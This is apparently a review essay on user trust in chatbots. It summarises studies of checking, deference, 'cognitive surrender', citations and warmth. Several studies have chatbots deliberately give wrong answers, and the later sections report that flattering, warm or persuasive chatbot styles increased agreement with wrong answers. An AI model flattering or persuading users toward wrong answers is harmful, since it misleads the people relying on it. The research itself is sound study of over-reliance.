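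Chatbot users can ask follow-up questions about an answer, which readers can't do with a printed page or a list of links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to an answer that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. That is about a hundred times the rate at which Wikipedia readers click on references, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the chatbot figure excludes everyone who read an answer and left without replying. Asking the chatbot also takes little effort, but the reply comes from the system that made the original claim, so it may be less likely to reveal an error.

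In the same records, about 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but 1.33% contained a web address. A small audit found that only about two-thirds of the apparent appeals to authority were real, which would reduce the 32% to about 21%. The saved conversations may also have lost some links that users saw. Still, answers appealed to authority much more often than they included a link, so the fifth prediction matters even where a chatbot cites nothing.

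Finally, people may come to chatbots already suspicious of AI. Sadeddine and colleagues describe a randomised study in which ChatGPT reasoned better about complex medical cases than doctors using it, and suggest that the doctors may have resisted its advice. The doctors may also have asked it poor questions. High expectations can produce a similar reaction. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), an experiment on video recommendations, found that people who trusted machines more were more negative about recommendations they knew came from a machine, perhaps because the choices disappointed them. Under the decision rule, a suspicious user starts with a higher estimate of p and should check more. If they can't or won't check, they can act on their suspicion only by discounting everything the chatbot says, so they will reject right answers along with wrong ones.

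## Chatbots compared with search engines and encyclopedia pages in randomised trials

Researchers can test these predictions directly by giving people the same task and randomly assigning them a chatbot or an older source. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues did this with 90 American online workers in spring 2023, reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). Participants imagined running a city delivery business and, in each of five tasks, chose between two SUVs. The right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine built on Bing, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. This tool answered in sentences but gave no sources and couldn't refer back to earlier questions.

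The first four tasks used popular vehicles that GPT-3.5 usually described correctly. The fifth involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task specified cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but GPT-3.5 tended to give the figure with the seats up, which made the 4Runner appear to have less space than the other vehicle when it had more.

| | Language model | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 1.6 min | 3.4 min |
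| Queries per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Vehicles, measurements and calculations mentioned per query | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Correct choices, 4Runner task | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the search experience, out of 5 | 4.41 | 3.10 |

The small difference on the first four tasks was not statistically significant. On the 4Runner task, people using the language model were right about half the time, roughly what they would have achieved by guessing.

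Of the 51 people who used the language model, 27 got wrong information about the 4Runner, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. None of them reworded the question or looked up a single measurement to check the answer. The 24 who chose correctly had never received the wrong information, so the 47% understates how readily people deferred. All 11 people who made four or more queries got correct information, whereas 23 of the 30 who made only one got a wrong answer, mostly after pasting in the whole question. The two groups in the trial rated the tools they had used about equally reliable, so the people who had been misled apparently didn't know it.

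Accepting the fifth answer was arguably reasonable, because the tool had usually been right until then and saved nearly two minutes a task. Someone spending their own money on a vehicle would have more reason to ask again. Spatharioti and colleagues picked the 4Runner because GPT-3.5 got it wrong, so the experiment can't show how often such errors occur. A current model might well give the right figure. The finding that nobody questioned the wrong figure is more likely to still hold, though in a second experiment people asked again more often when the tool highlighted doubtful figures.

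Other comparisons also found that people like the newer tools. In *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2025), Liang, Wu and colleagues had people do three types of task with Bing Chat, which cites its sources, and repeated the study with ordinary Bing. Bing Chat took less effort and gave a better experience, and users found it no less credible. In *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023), Xu, Feng and Chen randomly assigned people (95, according to the news site The Decoder) to one tool or the other. Better-educated people performed better with Google, but education made little difference with ChatGPT. This would be a benefit if ChatGPT helped people who find searching hard, but the gap could also have narrowed because the best searchers did worse.

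### Equal averages and uncaught errors

People in a trial can be equally accurate on average with two tools but catch far fewer errors with one of them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 online workers 20 claims each to judge as true or false. The claims were hard because they came from a game in which people write statements about Wikipedia facts to fool other players. The researchers split the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and a third saw a short explanation of why the claim was true or false, written by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 based its explanations on the same ten passages and reached the right verdict 78% of the time.

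People judged 73% of claims correctly after reading the passages and 74% after reading the explanations, compared with 59% for those who had no help. The explanations took 1.0 minute per claim and the passages 2.5. These figures combine claims that GPT-3.5 got right with claims it got wrong. The next table separates the two sets for every group, including the groups that never saw GPT-3.5's verdict.

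| What people saw | Correct where GPT-3.5 was right | Correct where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Compared with passages, an explanation raised accuracy by 8 points on the claims GPT-3.5 got right and lowered it by 19 points on those it got wrong. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of claims, so across all claims the gain averaged about 6 points (0.78 × 8) and the loss about 4 (0.22 × 19), which left overall accuracy similar with either.

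Whether explanations or passages help people more depends on how often the model is wrong. On these figures, the two would help equally if the model were wrong about 30% of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages, even if they still followed 65% of the wrong explanations. A newer model could therefore easily outperform passages in such a trial without its users becoming any better at spotting mistakes.

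This assumes that people would treat a better model's mistakes the same way, but they might catch even fewer. The most common reason for rejecting a wrong explanation (41%) was that it contradicted itself. In one, GPT-3.5 labelled a claim about where a judge died and was buried false, then gave facts that supported it. Newer models presumably make such obvious mistakes less often. People also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so most errors don't seem to have made them suspicious.

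Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly help. People spent time reading both, and most said they based their judgements on the passages. Yet they were right on only 43% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages alone. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Showing arguments for both sides significantly reduced over-reliance, but it also removed much of the benefit when GPT-3.5 was right, because its arguments for the wrong side could be persuasive too.

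The passages in this trial were also better than what a real search might find. The researchers' software had already selected them all from Wikipedia, whereas people searching online in Aslett and colleagues' study often got links to unreliable sites. Si and colleagues' conclusion that reading the sources is more reliable holds only if the reader can find good sources.

### Medical self-assessment

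People in the trials above accepted wrong answers, but in a much larger trial of medical advice they often failed to take up right ones. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten invented cases, such as a person with a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They chose a level of care on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed in advance on the right level of care for each case, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

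Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. For most, this was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Bean and colleagues also gave the cases directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
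| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all the groups, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and they tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

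The table shows information being lost at two points. First, people left out symptoms that the model needed. Of 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and the person added more later in only seven of those. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

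Second, people didn't pick out the right suggestion when they got one. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, 39% of them relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. It's hard to call this over-reliance, because participants had to choose among several suggestions with little medical knowledge, whereas the SUV tool gave its users one answer to accept or reject. At least one participant did test the chatbot, by holding back a detail and using it to judge the conditions it suggested.

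The comparison was demanding for the chatbots, because many people in the control group used a health service website that doctors had presumably helped to write. The chatbots might have beaten a control group that chose its sources less carefully. The cases were also written descriptions that deliberately included irrelevant details. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written case could tell them, but may be too frightened or ill to describe it well.

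Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The older models already named a relevant condition in over 90% of cases when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could add little. A newer model would help more by asking about missing symptoms and making clear which possibility matters most. Developers can't easily test for this without human participants. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores on each case were unrelated to real people's scores.

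### When people have both tools

Outside a trial, people can choose a tool and switch to another. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, gave 22 people in Germany a screen with Bing results on one side and a GPT-3.5 chat on the other. The chat gave no sources unless asked. Participants thought aloud while answering four of the medical questions that Pogacar and colleagues had used. Because participants chose which tool to use, this study, unlike the trials above, can't show which tool caused better or worse answers.

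| Question (correct answer) | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before, out of 7 | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? (no) | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? (yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? (no) | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

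People became much more confident whether or not their final answer was right. On every question they moved towards saying that the treatment works, which made them more accurate about the two effective treatments and less accurate about the two ineffective ones. White and Hassan's audit of a search engine had found the same bias in medical results, so the problem may come from what is written about treatments as much as from either tool.

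People answered correctly in 20 of the 26 tasks where they used only search (77%), 13 of the 17 where they used only the chat (76%), and 21 of the 45 where they used both (47%). People mostly used both for the antioxidant and traction questions, which they found hardest, so the lower figure is not good evidence that combining the tools makes people less accurate.

The clearest difference was in how often people checked answers. In the 17 chat-only tasks, Mayerhofer and colleagues saw one attempt to verify an answer, by someone who asked the chatbot which studies supported it. With search, people often looked at where a page came from or when it was published, but those who made such checks were no more likely to be right (a correlation of 0.03). Yazan and colleagues also found that opening more web pages did not predict a correct answer. Glancing at a web address is a weak check, and when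 most pages repeat the same mistake, even a careful comparison may seem to confirm it.

Eight people switched from search to the chat because they were dissatisfied with the search results. People generally didn't leave the chat for that reason, since the chatbot always gave an answer. Those who went back to search usually did so because they doubted the chatbot. People who used only the chat had been more confident of their answer beforehand (3.5 out of 7, compared with 2.2 for those who used both), so some of them may not have checked because they thought they already knew. However, Mayerhofer and colleagues found no matching difference in how often the two groups' first answers were right.

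The exact percentages mean little because the study had 22 participants, most of them well educated and all aware that a researcher was listening. GPT-3.5 also had no web access. Many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources, which makes checking easier but may make it seem less necessary.

### The same text in a chat window

In most of these studies, the tools gave people different information, so it is hard to tell whether the conversational style itself affects judgement. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) kept the text the same and changed only how people received it. In June 2023, 556 people in the UK received short answers on six subjects, including appendicitis and the Titanic. Some read them on what looked like a Wikipedia page, some watched a recording of ChatGPT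 typing them out, and others watched a video of Amazon's Alexa speaking them. Half the answers contained two to four errors, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. In October, 666 people took part in a second experiment with four of the six subjects, and about half of them saw versions without brand names.

In both experiments, people rated accurate answers as more credible than flawed ones, but the gap was narrower with Alexa than with the static page. With ChatGPT, the gap was significantly narrower than with the static page in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.21). Anderl and colleagues present the narrower gap as common to both conversational formats, but their results support this more firmly for Alexa's speech than for ChatGPT's text. Brand names made no difference.

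The same people said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with 4,927 Americans, found lower average trust in AI search than in conventional search when both showed the same information. A person can therefore trust chatbots less in general and still trust a particular wrong answer from one too much.

Anderl and colleagues suggest that a conversation makes people feel they are dealing with an intelligent being, and that they then assume it is truthful, as they ordinarily would with a speaker. Participants reported more of this feeling with ChatGPT and Alexa, and those who felt it more gave higher credibility ratings. But the researchers did not vary the feeling independently, and they acknowledge that they can't show the feeling caused the higher ratings. They also cite an earlier study that found no difference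 in credibility between ChatGPT, Wikipedia and plain text when the conversational format was less obvious.

About 7% of participants in each experiment admitted looking facts up online, and the share did not differ between the formats. Anderl and colleagues excluded these people from the analysis, so the results describe only those who judged the text unaided. Participants only watched someone else's conversation, and asking their own questions might strengthen the effect. The age of the model matters little because the researchers wrote the answers, but people in 2023 were still getting used to chatbots and may react differently now.

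Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) found a clearer effect in a newer experiment, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*. They showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The false texts promoted drinking urine as a therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. The table gives average credibility ratings out of 5.

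| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no significant difference to how credible people found the true texts, but they found the false ones more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, and more credible still on a forum. Since the forum posts were presented as written by people, the machine heuristic can't explain the whole pattern. Conversation may be part of the reason, but the forum poster also had a username that suggested medical expertise, and the article carried a photograph. How often participants used language models was unrelated to how credible they found the ChatGPT texts.

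On average, these participants weren't deceived by the false texts, which they rated below the midpoint of the scale in every format. They rated even the true texts only slightly above it. The sample was 80% female and mostly students, and two false texts are too few to represent health misinformation in general.

### Biased answers about a voting system

Epstein and colleagues had shown that biased rankings and answer boxes could shift the opinions of undecided people. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preregistered experiment published in August 2026, tested this idea with AI answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants got information slanted for or against the system, in a neutral or flattering tone.

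The slant strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. This extends the earlier results to a real policy and to AI answers, but it doesn't show that a biased chatbot is more persuasive than a biased list of links, because all four groups got AI answers. It is also unclear how far either slant moved people from the views they would otherwise have held, since no group received balanced information.

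People who believed in the machine heuristic were more easily swayed by the slant, as Sundar's theory would predict. Those who already trusted AI were less easily swayed, which is harder to explain. Perhaps they had used it enough to recognise a one-sided answer, but trust was not randomised, so other differences between trusting and distrustful people could also account for the result. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted AI were more easily swayed, although they measured trust only after the task. People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the flattery, probably because they had something to compare the answer with.

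## What people do when the chatbot is wrong

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can still avoid the mistake by looking up the answer, admitting that they don't know, or relying on their own judgement. In several experiments from 2026, researchers planted wrong answers and let participants do at least one of these things.

### Who checks

Yazan and colleagues tried to recreate ordinary searching. Each question appeared alongside a chatbot answer with working links. People could then ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for Google results, or use any other tool. One question was which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Some people saw the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others saw a wrong one, Asian elephants.

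Whether people checked an answer depended almost entirely on the person. Nearly three-quarters of the sample either opened ordinary web pages for all six questions (82 people) or never opened one (63 people). People were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This is partly because the researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure, but a chatbot's real mistakes often look like its correct answers too.

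In written comments after the task, 115 of the 199 people said they checked answers under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people opened ordinary web pages for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of those 115 did so for every question or for none. A few may have meant that they checked with other chatbots, which the researchers counted separately.

People with more trust in chatbots checked their answers less. Those whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary web page. That figure compares people who are otherwise equally inclined to check, and the difference would be much smaller across a sample this varied. Trusting people were more likely to send the chatbot a follow-up message, so if they had doubts, they raised them with the chatbot that had given the original answer. One participant,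 who used ChatGPT throughout the day, wrote "I kind of blindly trust it". Some people may have reported high trust afterwards to justify not having checked.

Even the people who checked the chatbot's answers rarely used its links, which accounted for about 1% of the ordinary pages they opened. This fits the prediction that few users will open the sources, though these people often skipped them because they preferred to run their own search.

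Yazan and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with seven AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "prompt". Those who knew the terms better did not check more, but when the chatbot was wrong, a one-standard-deviation increase in knowledge was associated with about 50% higher odds of a correct answer. They may have been better at weighing what they found. People who felt familiar with a question's topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they recognised a famous wrong answer. For example, the study of whether elephants recognise themselves in mirrors is better known than the earlier one on dolphins.

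The best predictor of disagreement with the chatbot was the belief that the question was too hard for it. An increase of one standard deviation in this belief lowered the odds of accepting a wrong answer by 85%, but it also lowered the odds of accepting a right one by 79%. Here too, it is unclear whether the belief or the disagreement came first, because people rated the difficulty after answering, and someone who had just found a contradictory web page would naturally conclude that the question was hard.

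These proportions may not hold for the public. Most people who began the survey left after the introduction, and those who stayed may be unusual. Yazan and colleagues attribute the dropout to the browser extension that participants had to install. Every group in the experiment also had a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one made people check less.

### Whether checking helped

Visits to other AI sources, such as other chatbots and search engines' AI summaries, predicted a correct answer, while visits to ordinary web pages did not. This could mean that a second chatbot is a better check than a web search, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using one as an alternative.

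The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's answers but not who checked them or how. People may open more web pages when they find a question hard, which would make web searches look useless even if they helped. And people who consult a second chatbot may be more careful or better at asking questions.

To test whether consulting a second chatbot made people more accurate, Yazan and colleagues compared people with one another and then compared each person's behaviour across questions. People who generally used other AI sources more were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used these sources more. This suggests that the second chatbot wasn't responsible for their higher accuracy, although people whose use varied little between questions contribute little to the second comparison.

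Consulting other AI sources also predicted accuracy only when the first chatbot was right; when it was wrong, the link was small and not statistically significant. A second AI may therefore have reassured people about correct answers more than it exposed wrong ones. The researchers wrote the questions around details chatbots tend to miss, so a second chatbot could easily have made the same mistake.

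Web pages could repeat the mistake as well, because the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question. One question asked which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer.

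One of the supposedly correct answers is also debatable. Participants did worst on the question of when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, in France, and the chatbot's "wrong" answer was 2000. But Estonia had established a legal basis for internet access in 2000, so a participant could have read the sources carefully, chosen that year, and still been counted as over-reliant.

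### Saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on deference record which answer people choose, but not whether they would rather not answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline to answer. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got almost all of the questions wrong.

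In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In the second, the researchers replaced the live model with recordings of its wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a search engine's AI summary does.

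| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI gave more answers in total but fewer correct ones. Some people must therefore have given the AI's wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right.

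People with AI were also much more confident. In the third experiment, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it. People without AI declined to answer more often and presumably reported low confidence when they did, which could explain part of the gap. But even if they had reported zero confidence every time they declined, their confidence in the answers they gave would have averaged only about 36.

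Payment made people more cautious about the AI. They consulted it for about 4.5 of the six questions in the fourth experiment, down from 5.3 without payment, and gave more correct answers. They also said "I don't know" more often in the last two experiments, but still far less often than people who had no AI. In the fourth experiment, the paid group with AI answered about 76% of questions wrongly. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for the paid group without AI and zero for a person who declined every question.

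Marcoccia and colleagues expected the AI to weaken the effect of payment on declining, but it did not do so significantly in any of the three experiments. They didn't record whether people looked anything up, so the extra correct answers could have come from memory, guessing or a search engine.

The researchers chose questions that the AI gets wrong because, they argue, a drop in "I don't know" answers could reflect sensible delegation if the AI were reliable, but not if it were bad. This argument judges people by the outcome. Participants had no way of knowing that this AI was nearly always wrong about films, and the chatbots they had used before were presumably right much more often. Someone who doesn't remember a turtle's colour and accepts a chatbot's answer may be acting reasonably by Fok and Weld's strategy-based standard. The experiments do show that people rarely treat such an answer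 as too doubtful to use, even when a mistake costs them money.

The choice of questions also limits what can be concluded about newer models from the accuracy figures. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed to name the car that a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right about the rest. ChatGPT-5.5 answered five of the six correctly, according to the researchers' answer key. A person who copied all its answers would have scored 83%, about three times what people managed alone, but would still have named the wrong car. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

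### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which is deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3 that can support or replace the other two.

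They tested this with seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could open a chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

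In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to an AI chatbot. Those with access opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without it, and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

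| Experiment | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure applies only to people who opened the chat, as Shaw points out in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Overall, people who had AI available opened the chat and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles for which it was wrong (0.528 × 0.798).

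Some of the people who gave the AI's wrong answer would also have made the same mistake alone, because it was the intuitive answer. A comparison with people who had no AI avoids this problem, and it shows that wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all the puzzles. If the AI affected only people who opened the chat, the drop was about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. This is a large effect, but much smaller than the 80% figure suggests.

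Payment and feedback together roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20% to 42%. But they raised unaided accuracy by about 22 points and accuracy with a wrong AI by only about 15. People who got both scored 19 points lower with a wrong AI than alone, compared with 12 points lower for the others. The difference between these gaps is uncertain because each person solved only one puzzle unaided in this experiment. Still, the results suggest that even motivated people were much less accurate when they consulted a bad source. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy overall, but people followed the AI's wrong answers about as often as without a limit (72% and 75%).

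Each standard deviation of additional trust in AI was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, though people rated their trust after the task, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow a wrong answer. They may not have been more vigilant in general, because someone who can solve the puzzle has their own answer to compare with the AI's. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often and did better when the AI was wrong.

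The argument is weakest where it infers surrender from these results. Across the three experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it in 73% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classified as surrender. In another 20%, people rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which Shaw and Nave classified as offloading. Neither label depends on how much people thought. Someone who read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. So would someone who deliberately delegated an unimportant puzzle, although that fits the paper's own description of offloading. Shaw and Nave concede that surrender can be sensible, or even the best policy, when the AI is better than the person.

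Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) list 18 studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Nearly all examined whether people relied on an answer, but only six examined whether people checked it and two whether they doubted it. They conclude that researchers have yet to show that people scrutinise AI advisers provided by organisations, such as customer service chatbots, less than ordinary search or other sources. Shaw and Nave compared AI with no help, so their results can't show that people surrender to a chatbot more readily than to a textbook or a friend. Students in Skitka's 1990s research also followed most of the wrong instructions from a much simpler aid.

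In *What does the CRT measure?* (2022), which predates this debate, Levy argues that poor scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test may come from rational processes. If so, even people who give the tempting answer without any AI are not necessarily failing to think.

Claims about surrender have meanwhile grown. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the business school where Shaw and Nave work, presents their argument that AI is as influential as intuition and deliberation in decisions today. Seven puzzles with an optional chat window cannot establish that. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, use the term for a trend among students on a mathematics website. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% over eleven quarters, relative to problems that are harder to paste into a chatbot. Response times showed no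 such trend in supervised tests, where students couldn't use AI. The records are good evidence that students used AI to do their work, but a student may deliberately copy an answer just to finish an assignment.

### Whether people learn that a chatbot is unreliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people stop following a bad chatbot after using it repeatedly. Participants answered 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability, each with two options, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how far participants would follow the assistant after the first four.

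When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed them 38% and 48% of the time, which was not a significant difference. People were generally willing to follow the assistant at first and became less willing only when they had evidence of its mistakes.

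Their failure to learn without feedback is understandable. In the first two experiments, the opening conversations covered two questions that the person had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. An assistant would agree with them on two and disagree on two whether it was always right or always wrong. They could have noticed weak arguments, but counting disagreements couldn't help them. The rules also barred them from looking anything up. In daily life, people sometimes ask a chatbot about things they know, and they could take its errors there as a warning about its other answers.

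Still, the result supports Parasuraman and Manzey's account of why people stop checking. It also suggests that feedback contributed to the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where participants got feedback and payment together.

In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts. A good record also increased people's willingness to follow AI advisers more than their willingness to follow human ones.

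### Warmth, flattery and fluency

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned people to a neutral chatbot or a warm one that gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it (p = 0.03). They suggest that when sources conflict, warmth nudges people towards the chatbot's answer without their noticing.

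They emphasise that warmth significantly increased agreement only when the chatbot's answer was wrong. But the estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large, at 1.9 times the odds of agreeing (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether or not the chatbot is right. Across all answers, the effect was not significant (p = 0.077). Warmth also had no significant effect on checking or accuracy. It could raise agreement with wrong answers without lowering accuracy much, because each question had three wrong options and people who rejected the chatbot's could still pick another.

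People rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 5.7 for the warm one, so a larger contrast might have a larger effect. Only seven people mentioned the tone in their comments, and four of them saw it as a drawback. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse.

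Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people in the conversations they analysed. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may have been more common in conversations that were already going well. The experiment on ranked-choice voting did vary flattery, which had a small effect on attitudes.

Jones and colleagues also found that conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of which option the AI considered correct. That could be because of their style, but a conversation of up to five minutes also gives reasons and answers objections. Anderl and colleagues kept the text the same and found that presenting it as a chat had a much less consistent effect.

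Fluency is the explanation that researchers mention most often but have tested least in these experiments. Shaw and Nave suggest that people accept wrong answers partly because the answers are fluent, as do Marcoccia and colleagues, but neither group varied the writing. To test this, researchers would need to give people polished and clumsy versions of the same wrong answer and count how many people accept each. They would also need to do this with right answers, since clumsy writing might just make people doubt right and wrong answers alike.

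## Effects of citations on trust and checking

A chatbot's links can help people spot wrong answers, but they can also make an answer more believable when the sources barely support it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites earlier experiments that suggest both effects. Which effect is stronger depends on how often people open the sources and what they find there.

### Relevant and random citations

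In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 online participants each asked GPT-4, now a very old model, ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address when the cursor was held over them. Some people got addresses that a Google search had returned for the answer, while others got addresses taken at random from other participants' questions.

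People trusted answers with citations more, and five citations had no more effect than one. They rated answers with random citations lower than answers with relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust. The evidence for this last claim is weaker than the evidence that citations raise trust in general. Their main analysis estimates a gain for having any citation and a separate loss for having a random one. Their direct comparison between random citations and none covers only the answers whose citations people looked at. The answers with random citations averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

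It is also odd that random citations lowered trust so much, because people could discover that a citation was random only by holding the cursor over it, and they did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). However, 42% of the people with citations looked at least once, and those who noticed may have become suspicious of later answers too. The groups may also have differed by chance. The researchers compared the three citation groups as if the roughly 3,000 ratings were independent, although each person gave ten, so the results are less certain than the significance tests suggest.

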